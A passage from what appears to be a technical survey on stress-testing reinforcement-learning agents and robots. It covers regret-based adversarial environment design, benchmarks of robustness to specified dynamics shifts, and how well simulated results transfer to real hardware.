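4. The designer and the second agent learn to increase this estimate, and the tested agent learns to reduce it.
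5. The designer builds a new maze, and the process repeats.

If the designer walls off the goal, both agents score zero and the designer gets no reward. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent solves quickly and the tested agent fails. This favours the easiest mazes that the tested agent can't yet solve, so the mazes get harder as that agent improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested five agents per method on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts per agent at each maze. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, agents trained against a lowest-return adversary in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes in none. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the other agents in none. Five agents per method is a small sample, but training on random mazes doesn't seem to prepare an agent for long, winding routes.

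Another experiment let an adversary apply torques to the joints of a simulated hopper, with a limit that rose from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to all of it. Once the limit reached full strength, the lowest-return adversary kept the hopper's reward at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the agents trained with it performed better when mass and friction changed. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the lowest-return method, which depends on a well-chosen force limit.

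Other training methods have since outperformed PAIRED. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. On fairly easy random terrain, the Go1 robot succeeded 28.9% of the time after PAIRED training, 34.9% after training on random terrain of full difficulty, and 62.3% after a hand-designed curriculum that moves robots to harder ground as they succeed. PAIRED was among the best methods only on the Spot robot, where all fourteen scored within 3.8 percentage points of each other on the same terrain.

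This matters less for testing, because a test only has to find failures, while a curriculum has to supply environments the agent can learn from. To turn PAIRED into a test, one would freeze the tested agent and train only the designer and the second agent. The designer could still be a weak point. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers trained by reinforcement learning tend to produce environments that vary too little, and that a designer can learn little about which block mattered from a single score for a finished maze.

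### Estimated regret is only as good as the second agent

If the second agent follows policy π_A, the gap between the two agents' expected returns is

$$R(\pi_A,P)-R(\pi,P)=\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,P)-\big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi_A,P)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the second agent's own regret, which is never negative, so the gap never overstates the tested agent's regret. On the oily floor, the gap is the full 0.519 if the second agent creeps, but zero if it walks, because it then falls as often as the tested agent. A positive gap therefore proves that the tested agent could have done better, while a gap of zero may only mean that both agents have the same weakness.

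That argument requires average returns. PAIRED uses the second agent's best return, which makes sense in a maze where the same moves always have the same result. With random dynamics, the best return can be high because of luck. Suppose every policy succeeds in 25% of attempts. At least one of ten attempts will succeed 94% of the time, so the estimated regret averages about 0.69 although the true regret is zero. A tester who varies slipperiness or motor noise should compare averages over fresh episodes.

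Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much the estimate can matter. In most of their training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. Training on randomly sampled mazes led to this mistake unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods avoided it at 1%, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The experiment changed the cheese's position but not how the mouse's movements worked, so it is only indirect evidence about dynamics shifts.

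In a second task, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had few keys and many chests, so the mouse learned to value keys too highly. Mazes with many keys and few chests exposed this problem, but a high score was unlikely to happen by chance in them. The best return seen so far was therefore too low an estimate of the best possible return, and ACCEL, a regret-based method that makes small edits to stored mazes, did worse than random training. When the estimate alone was replaced with the exact value from a graph search, ACCEL succeeded at every non-zero proportion of these mazes tested.

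Many methods estimate regret from the tested agent's own experience, without a second agent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes such estimates as unavoidable in complex environments, where nobody can compute the optimal policy. Mead and colleagues argue that two popular estimates overlook the hardest mazes because both require the agent to do well at least once. Their alternative is based on drops in the agent's expected return. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start, reaches a spot from which it expects 0.8, and then gets lost. In a deterministic maze, the agent could have repeated the moves to that spot for an expected return of about 0.8, ignoring discounting, so its regret at the start is at least 0.5.

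In mazes where some goals lie behind a locked door, this estimate clearly improved training. But an impossible maze gets a high score if the agent wrongly expects a return of 0.8 there, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This rule is reasonable for training, but in a test it would discard the solvable environments where the agent always fails, which are the ones a tester most wants to find.

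### Searching for avoidable failures in finished controllers

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses regret to test agents after training. Its method, REGUARD, replaces the second agent with a portfolio of established hand-written controllers. REGUARD measures regret on each candidate sequence of network conditions against the controller that performs best on that sequence. The operator limits the search to realistic conditions, for example by capping packet loss or how fast capacity changes.

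The experiments tested three learned controllers: Pensieve, which sets the quality of streamed video, Sage, which sets how fast data is sent, and Park, which distributes jobs among servers. REGUARD found conditions in which each performed 43% to 64% worse than the portfolio. In one case, a fast link occasionally dropped packets. A standard controller called BBR used nearly all of the link's capacity, but Sage slowed down so sharply after each loss that its throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. A search for the lowest reward would tend to find a network outage instead, where the low reward would not be due to a flaw in Sage.

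The gaps were at least 57% larger than those found by the strongest competing searches, and up to six times larger. Some advantage is expected because REGUARD maximises the same gap that the comparison measures. The repair gives better evidence that the failures were avoidable. Hè and colleagues compared each controller's decisions with those of the successful portfolio member and turned the differences into simple rules that override the controller in risky states. One round of repair shrank the gaps by 79% to 85%.

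They also prove a bound on how much the search can miss. If ẽ is the scenario found and e* the true worst one, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\tilde e)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Regret}(e^*)-\varepsilon-\delta(e^*).$$

Here ε measures how far the search stopped from its optimum, and δ(e*) is the portfolio's shortfall from the best possible performance in the worst scenario, e*. Usually neither is known. If every member of the portfolio fails in e*, δ(e*) can be as large as the regret, and the bound then gives no information. The measured gap is still a lower bound on the controller's worst regret, apart from sampling error.

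A reference agent can also make scores less noisy. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) compares a motion planner with a reference planner in the same adversarial scene. If both planners' scores vary equally between scenes, the difference between their scores varies less than either score alone whenever their correlation exceeds 0.5. The paper also proves that reducing regret against a fixed reference is the same as increasing return once the scenes are fixed, so using regret matters when choosing the scenes.

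*WhatIf* (2026) applies the idea to individual failures of a robot that handles objects. It infers the physical conditions of a failed attempt, such as mass and friction, and simulates other actions under the same conditions. If none would have done better, the regret is zero and the failure is due to the situation. A tester could sort the failures from a lowest-return search in the same way.

### When the agent can't tell which environment it is in

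Regret compares the agent with a policy chosen for the specific environment, so the comparison assumes knowledge of the environment that the agent may not have. If the robot can't see the oil, it has to act the same way on dry and oily floors, at least at first, and will get less than the best possible return on at least one of them. Training can't remove this part of the regret.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* shows that such environments can dominate a regret-based search. In its example, some mazes are T-shaped, with a hidden goal on the left or the right. The agent earns 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1. In ordinary mazes, regret is at most 0.9, so the designer keeps choosing T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent never gets good at the ordinary ones. Beukman,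 Coward and colleagues (2024) call this *regret stagnation*.

Their refinement solves the problem in stages. It first minimises the largest regret as usual, then fixes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations that could occur in the environments the designer chose. Next, it searches the remaining environments for the highest regret, improves the agent's behaviour there, and repeats the process. In theory, neither the largest regret overall nor the largest regret in the remaining environments increases from one stage to the next.

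The algorithm, ReMiDi, worked well in experiments built to cause stagnation. In one, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the designer could hide the answer while multiplying the reward by ten. When the answer was hidden, ReMiDi and the standard regret-based method both succeeded about one time in 64, which is the best possible. When it was visible, ReMiDi agents always succeeded, while the standard agents failed because they had hardly ever trained with the answer visible. In a similar test on a simulated two-legged walker, ReMiDi scored 344, compared with 126 for the standard method and 148 for an adversary that selected environments by lowest return.

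Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imprecise estimates of regret keep the designer from settling on the same environments. ReMiDi also has to know which observations each environment can produce. A tester should compare the agent with the best single policy for all the environments the agent can't tell apart, because a robot that moves slowly on a dry floor isn't making a mistake if it can't tell whether the floor is oily.

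### Policies that tie in the worst case

A jammed door gives every policy the same worst-case return, but policies can also tie without an impossible environment dominating the whole set. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states. The agent starts in a state with no reward, and its goal is to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. Its first action gets there with probability ξ and its second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0 neither action works, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. At ξ = 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action gives a return of 4.5 and always taking the second gives 6.2. The first action is never better than the second, but worst-case return doesn't distinguish between them.

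Abate and colleagues say that one policy *strictly dominates* another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no policy strictly dominates it. They prove that for every s-rectangular set, some policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. To find one, their algorithm keeps only the policies with the best worst-case return, then picks those with the highest return under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their returns change as the model moves away from either extreme.

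They tested this in a grid where the robot could make each move in two ways. One slipped with a known probability, and the other with at most that probability. Both were equally good in the worst case, but only the second was best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, chose the second in 21% to 90% of states, depending largely on which action the input listed first. Adding the search under the most favourable model raised this to 100%. On a grid of 10,000 states, this search added about six seconds to the original fifty.

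Best-effort is a weak requirement. On the slippery floor, walking and creeping are both best-effort, since walking is better when the floor is dry and creeping when it is oily. Minimax regret chooses between them, though it can also produce ties. The best-effort criterion also breaks only exact ties in worst-case return. If one policy's worst-case return is higher by 0.001, the algorithm keeps that policy even if it earns half as much as the other everywhere else. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work. A tester can deal with both cases by reporting returns in several environments as well as the minimum.

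### When the lowest return is the right measure

Suppose a hospital will use a robot to carry hot liquids only if it spills on fewer than 1% of trips. On one floor surface, even the best possible policy spills on 5% of trips, and the robot's policy matches that rate. Its regret is zero, so a search for high-regret environments would not select this floor. The hospital still needs to know about it, because spills can burn patients even when no policy could do better. It could then keep the robot off that floor or change the robot's hardware.

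Minimax regret can also select a policy that risks a loss the owner finds unacceptable. In a modified version of the example from Dennis and colleagues, policy B earns 100 in one environment and −50 in the other, while A still earns 0 in both. B's largest regret is 50 and A's is 100, so minimax regret selects B. If −50 stands for an injury, the owner should select A.

Part of this conflict disappears if the agent is allowed to refuse the task. If the reward counts a spill as worse than a refusal, a robot that spills liquid while carrying it across the dangerous floor has positive regret, because a second agent that refuses avoids the spills. But refusal doesn't help when the danger starts midway through the task, for example if a motor fails on the stairs.

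To check a policy against an absolute limit, the tester also needs a measure that doesn't depend on a second agent's skill, such as the guaranteed lower bound for a rectangular uncertainty set. The tester should first remove environments where no policy can succeed only because the uncertainty set allows impossible jumps. If the lowest return in the remaining environments is still below the required level, the tester can measure regret in the failing ones to see whether a better policy could help or the owner has to restrict where the robot works.

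## Benchmarks and hardware tests with specified shifts

A tester can also specify the changes in advance instead of using an adversary. A *specified shift* is a change chosen without regard to the agent, such as raising gravity by 20% or delaying motor commands by 8 milliseconds. The tester trains the agent in the nominal simulator, freezes it, and applies each change separately, comparing the average return with the return before the change.

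Testing with specified shifts avoids several of the difficulties with adversaries. Every agent faces the same conditions, and there is no search that might stop too early. Engineers also find it easier to relate "motors at 80% strength" to a worn robot than to interpret a KL radius of 0.07. The drawback is that the tests cover only the shifts somebody thought to include.

A specified shift need not stay constant. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control models, separates static shifts, which the tester sets before an episode, from interventions while the robot is working. A test of a frozen agent measures only the immediate loss in performance after a change. An agent that keeps learning may recover, so Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate loss separately from how fast and how far the agent recovers.

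### What 273 configurations found

*RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, applies this procedure to a large collection of robust learning algorithms. Of its 273 configurations, 220 change one factor at a time across several tasks, 44 compare sources of shift on a simulated hopper, and nine test combinations and their parts.

The 220 configurations cover 14 robust algorithms and six standard ones. On three simulated running and hopping bodies, gravity, body shape and motor strength each change by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% in either direction, giving four severity levels. Each algorithm trains five agents from different random seeds, and each agent runs 20 episodes per condition. To combine tasks, the benchmark rescales returns so that 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores. For the three bodies, these are the scores of a random policy and an expert.

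The robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, where both groups scored lower. If the lead came from robustness, one would expect it to start small and grow with the shift. The narrowing could be partly a floor effect, since agents that all fail get similar scores. But a lead of ten points under a 10% change suggests that some of the robust algorithms are simply better learners.

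Many robust algorithms in the benchmark modify a standard one, so a useful check is to compare each one's score with that of its base algorithm instead of with the average of all six standard algorithms.

| Type of robust algorithm | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, disturbed training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
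| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The last column covers fewer algorithms because some have no matching base. The 95% intervals for its last two entries include zero. Algorithms that train on generated futures had the largest lead over the average standard algorithm, but most of that lead came from a strong base. The online gains shrink less when measured against the matching base.

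The size of the change at each severity level also varies by task. In one maze, the four levels cut motor strength to 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of normal. In a door-opening task, the latch has two to five times its usual friction. The pooled score at the most severe level therefore combines results from a hopper with a 40% change in gravity and a maze with a 95% loss of motor strength.

### Declared targets and combined shifts

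Most robust algorithms are designed for a stated kind of shift, such as false sensor readings or changed dynamics. In the 44 configurations on the hopper, that target didn't reliably predict where an algorithm did best. The online algorithm that did best under false observations had trained against them, but it also did best under altered actions. Domain randomization did best under changed dynamics and also under delayed execution. Among the offline algorithms, the best one varied with the source of the shift.

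Domain randomization had some advantage in the larger grid. On the three running and hopping bodies, it trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%. The test varies the same factors, and its mildest level lies at the edge of that training range. The method's success is still useful evidence, but it says less about how the method would handle a change absent from training.

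The benchmark tested its strongest online and offline algorithms under combined shifts. The hopper task combined altered friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions, using settings borrowed from a humanoid robot project. A task in which a simulated arm pushes an object used a similar mixture, including a goal moved by 25 centimetres. In both tasks, both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores, and the combined shifts reduced performance more than any of the component shifts did alone.

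Changes in dynamics lowered scores more than any other single factor. Delay alone lowered the hopper's score by about two thirds, and moving the goal lowered the arm's by a quarter. But these comparisons depend on how much each factor changed. The arm's links could weigh anywhere from 3% of their normal mass to 32 times it, and the damping in its joints could be 1,800 times normal, so it is not surprising that changes in dynamics caused the biggest drop.

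None of the 273 configurations searches for the worst dynamics. The benchmark's adversarial operators act on observations and actions. The observation operator searches within a small range for the reading that most changes the agent's action. The action operators follow fixed rules, such as subtracting part of the command the agent just chose. The dynamics shifts are either specified or random. In one, the motors weaken steadily to 80% of normal strength. In another, a 60-newton force pushes the torso in a random direction at regular intervals.

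The action operators produce adverse dynamics, since the transition model can include a changed action, but they do not produce the worst dynamics in any set. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), another recent benchmark with "adversarial" in its title, tests 192 combinations of attack and defence, and every attack changes only what the agent observes.

### A robot policy and severities measured on hardware

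*RobustRLlib* also tests a *vision-language-action* policy, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The policy, π0.5, had learned from demonstrations to use two robot arms to put a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest image blur. The size of a change is a poor predictor of its harm. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while brightening altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced performance.

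The test ran in a simulator and scored how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration. A robot that dropped the battery could still move its joints correctly, so the 0.95 may overstate how well the robot did the task. Blur is also an observation shift, and results from one policy on one task can't establish that vision matters more than dynamics for such models in general.

The most useful idea in this part of the benchmark is to mark where conditions measured on a real robot fall on the severity scale. In hardware logs, the delay between command and execution was 83 milliseconds, and the noise in the commands was 0.020 radians. Both values fall at the second of the four levels, so for these two factors the first level is milder than ordinary operation and the third and fourth are harsher.

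Without such a mark, a tester can't tell whether failure at the third level matters. At 60 commands a second, 83 milliseconds is about five commands, so a policy that can handle a delay of only two commands would probably fail on the real robot even under normal conditions. The tester could also use the measured value to limit an adversary, instead of tuning a radius, by letting it vary the delay up to 83 milliseconds and search for the worst pattern.

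A single measured point describes how one robot behaved during logging. To learn how often the delay reaches 120 milliseconds, or what happens on an older machine, the tester needs logs from several robots over a longer period, just as setting a radius for different floors requires data from several floors.

Success rates alone also don't show whether an algorithm stays within physical limits. In another of the benchmark's simulated tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer when friction, mass, damping and delays were outside the training ranges. Two algorithms each succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but one stayed within its limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

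### Robust-Gymnasium and the Amazon study

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, covers more tasks but is less informative about finished agents. It provides over sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. For a simulated four-legged ant, one setting raises gravity to 14.7, about 1.5 times Earth's, and adds a wind of strength 1.0. Another samples gravity between 9.81 and 19.82 and wind between 0.8 and 1.2. For a hopper, the torso length varies from 0.3 to 0.5 and the foot length from 0.29 to 0.49.

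OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did considerably worse with these disturbances than in a stable environment. However, the disturbances were present during training as well as testing. In one schedule, gravity rises and falls from episode to episode, so the agent practises on the whole range. The experiment therefore shows how well OMPO learns in an unstable environment, but doesn't test how a trained agent copes with a change it did not see in training.

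Gu and colleagues also tested some agents with disturbances that appeared only after training, mostly random noise in observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew. In another experiment, a language model received the ant's state and reward and returned a slightly false state, which lowered the agent's performance more than uniform noise from the same range did. The language model was not used to change the dynamics.

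Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), at Amazon and New York University, tested agents on shifts that were less like those used in training. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, they trained agents against an adversary that slightly displaced the next state, by at most about 0.007. They then removed the adversary and varied body mass and friction, as stand-ins for changes that might occur naturally. Mass went up to about twice its normal value for the hopper and about 16 times for the ant. With ten seeds per algorithm, adversarial training helped on the hopper, the two-legged walker and the ant, but brought no clear benefit on HalfCheetah or the humanoid.

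So training against one kind of small disturbance can help with quite different, larger ones, though not dependably. Training against simple adversaries that learned a linear rule protected agents better than training against ones that followed the gradient of the agent's value network. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the gradient often points to where the value estimate is wrong, not to where the agent is in trouble.

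They also argue against using the minimum as a score, because a mass at which every agent fails makes all agents tie, just as the jammed door does. They instead use the area under the curve of return against mass or friction. Suppose one robot walks well until friction falls to 50% of normal, another only until it falls to 80%, and both fall over at 10%. Both robots have the same minimum, but the first has the larger area. A weakness of the area is that somebody has to decide how much each severity counts. With equal weights, good performance at 15 times normal mass counts as much as at twice normal mass, even though the latter is far more likely to matter.

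### From simulated shifts to real robots

A specified shift in a simulator is useful only if the real change has a similar effect. The evidence on this comes mainly from robot arms and concerns appearance more than dynamics.

Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, tested five models that had learned from demonstrations on 20 simulated tasks. They varied 14 factors, including colours, lighting, camera position, object size, mass and friction. Success fell by 30% to 50% across these factors, and by more than 75% when several changed together. To check the simulator, they rebuilt four tasks with a real arm and 3D-printed objects. The simulated and real results agreed moderately well, with an R² of 0.614. But the real tests did not vary mass or friction, so the comparison covers only changes in what the robot sees and in object size, which can affect the grip.

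Even under ordinary conditions, simulators vary in how well they predict real performance. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real picking tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) ranked nine models in simulation and on real robots and found correlations of 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure. Agreement was particularly poor on tasks that need precise alignment or complicated contact, such as inserting tubes.

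Picking up an object is probably easier to simulate than pushing one into a tight hole, which would explain much of the difference. It also means simulators are least reliable where friction and contact forces matter most, so a tester should trust a simulated friction shift less than a simulated lighting shift.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) addresses the more relevant question of whether a shift has the same effect in simulation and in reality. It compares policies under several changes to their surroundings and reports strong agreement between the two. Its main measure of disagreement is based on *rank violations*, cases where one policy beats another in simulation but not in reality. *REALM* (2025) uses the same measure to check a simulated benchmark of altered conditions against a real arm. DRAGEN's hardware trials add to this small body of evidence,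 as they ranked its grasping agents in the same order as the simulator had.

Hardware results can also be missing for the policies that fail worst. In the 2024 comparison, the operators stopped testing one policy on drawers after two real trials because it might have damaged the robot. Hardware tests of adversarial dynamics would have this problem more often, since the dynamics are chosen to make policies fail.

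### Do worst-case scores predict performance under specified shifts?

The studies above mostly ask whether robust *training* helps under specified shifts. The answer is a qualified yes, but it doesn't tell us whether a worst-case *test* would have picked the right agents. Few studies report both worst-case scores and scores under specified shifts for the same agents. The most informative numbers come from the experiments on slowly changing dynamics by Zouitine and colleagues, who scored 12 training methods both in the worst setting on their grid of 1,000 and on average over the grid. The average is a score under specified shifts, because the grid was the same for every agent. (The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite supports the same comparison.)

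Over all five bodies, the two rankings of the 12 methods have a correlation of only 0.37. Unrelated rankings of 12 methods would often produce a figure that large. Leaving out the four methods that could observe the physical parameters raises it to 0.60. The separate bodies differ enormously:

| Simulated body | Rank correlation, worst setting and average |
|---|---|
| Ant | −0.13 |
| Hopper | 0.23 |
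| Walker | 0.49 |
| Humanoid | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 |

Average and worst-case scores ranked the methods almost identically on HalfCheetah, but on the ant, the worst-case ranking would not have helped a tester choose an agent for typical conditions. Six methods had average scores of 1.45 to 1.73 on the ant, well above the 1.0 of the robust method M2TD3. In the worst setting, all six did about as badly as ordinary training, while M2TD3 did far better. Whether to prefer M2TD3 depends on whether the worst setting could really occur.

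Noise accounts for some of the disagreement. The scores of those six methods in the ant's worst setting are so close that another set of training runs could easily reorder them. But the comparison favors worst-case testing more than a real one would, because the minimum and the average come from the same grid and the same episodes. Results on specified shifts from another source, such as hardware logs, might agree with the worst case even less.

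All 12 methods ranked in the same order by their scores against the study's slow adversary as by their average scores. This is weak evidence for adversarial testing, though, because that adversary probably didn't often reach bad settings.

*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) also reports average and worst-case returns for the same algorithms. In its tests with disturbed actions, a learner without robust training had a good average return but an extreme drop in the worst case. A worst-case test is useful here because the average return did not reveal the drop. In their paper on static problems, Zouitine and colleagues also assess worst-case performance and generalisation to other settings.

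None of these studies compares each agent's score under its own worst-case dynamics with its performance under dynamics measured on real robots. A group could feasibly train 20 controllers for a small walking robot, set the adversary's limits from hardware logs, search for each controller's worst case in simulation, and then run all 20 on several robots with different wear and loads. Until somebody does this, there is some evidence that worst-case scores help find hidden failures, but very little that they predict which agent will do best.

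### Combinations nobody listed

Suppose a cart travelling at 2 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops in 1 metre. A wall is 1.8 metres ahead. On a wet floor, braking is a third weaker and the cart stops in 1.5 metres. If the floor is dry but the brake command arrives a quarter of a second late, it also stops in 1.5 metres. The cart passes both tests, but with both changes at once it needs 2 metres and hits the wall.

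The extra distances from the two changes simply add up, but a tester who changes one factor at a time still misses the crash. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten factors with eight altered settings each give 80 single changes but about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Random combinations help only if the dangerous region is large. If a failure requires six factors to be in the worst fifth of their ranges at the same time, random sampling finds it about once in 15,600 episodes.

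Timing causes the same problem. Suppose a hopper falls only if pushed from one side during a particular 1% of its stride. A push at a random moment from a random side would then topple it one time in 200. Twenty episodes with four pushes each would miss the weakness 67% of the time, and one fall in twenty episodes would barely change the average score. An adversary that responds to the hopper's state can wait for the right moment to push.

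Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, make this argument for four-legged robots. They point out that standard push tests cover few of the situations a robot meets, and they compare a learned adversary with four such tests, including constant pushes and pushes of maximum strength in random directions. In simulation, their adversary could push a walking robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but sideways in only one direction, and it learned to make the robot fall. They retrained the controller against these pushes. A new adversary that could push from both sides then made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the side the first one couldn't use, which a list of shifts based on the first failures would have missed.

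They also attacked a much stronger controller, used in an underground robotics competition, and made it lose its balance on flat ground. On the real robot they used false orientation readings and awkward commands, because they could control external forces only in simulation. Their hardware results therefore support the general method but don't confirm any adversarial change in dynamics.

Shi and colleagues made their attacks fairly believable by taking the limits from experience with robots in the field. They also penalised attacks that switched rapidly between extremes, since real orientation errors don't behave that way. Measured severities work well with adversarial search because they keep the individual changes realistic while the search looks for a combination and timing that nobody specified. The tester can then add what the search finds to the list of specified shifts for later agents,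 as long as nobody uses it to rank the agent it was built against.
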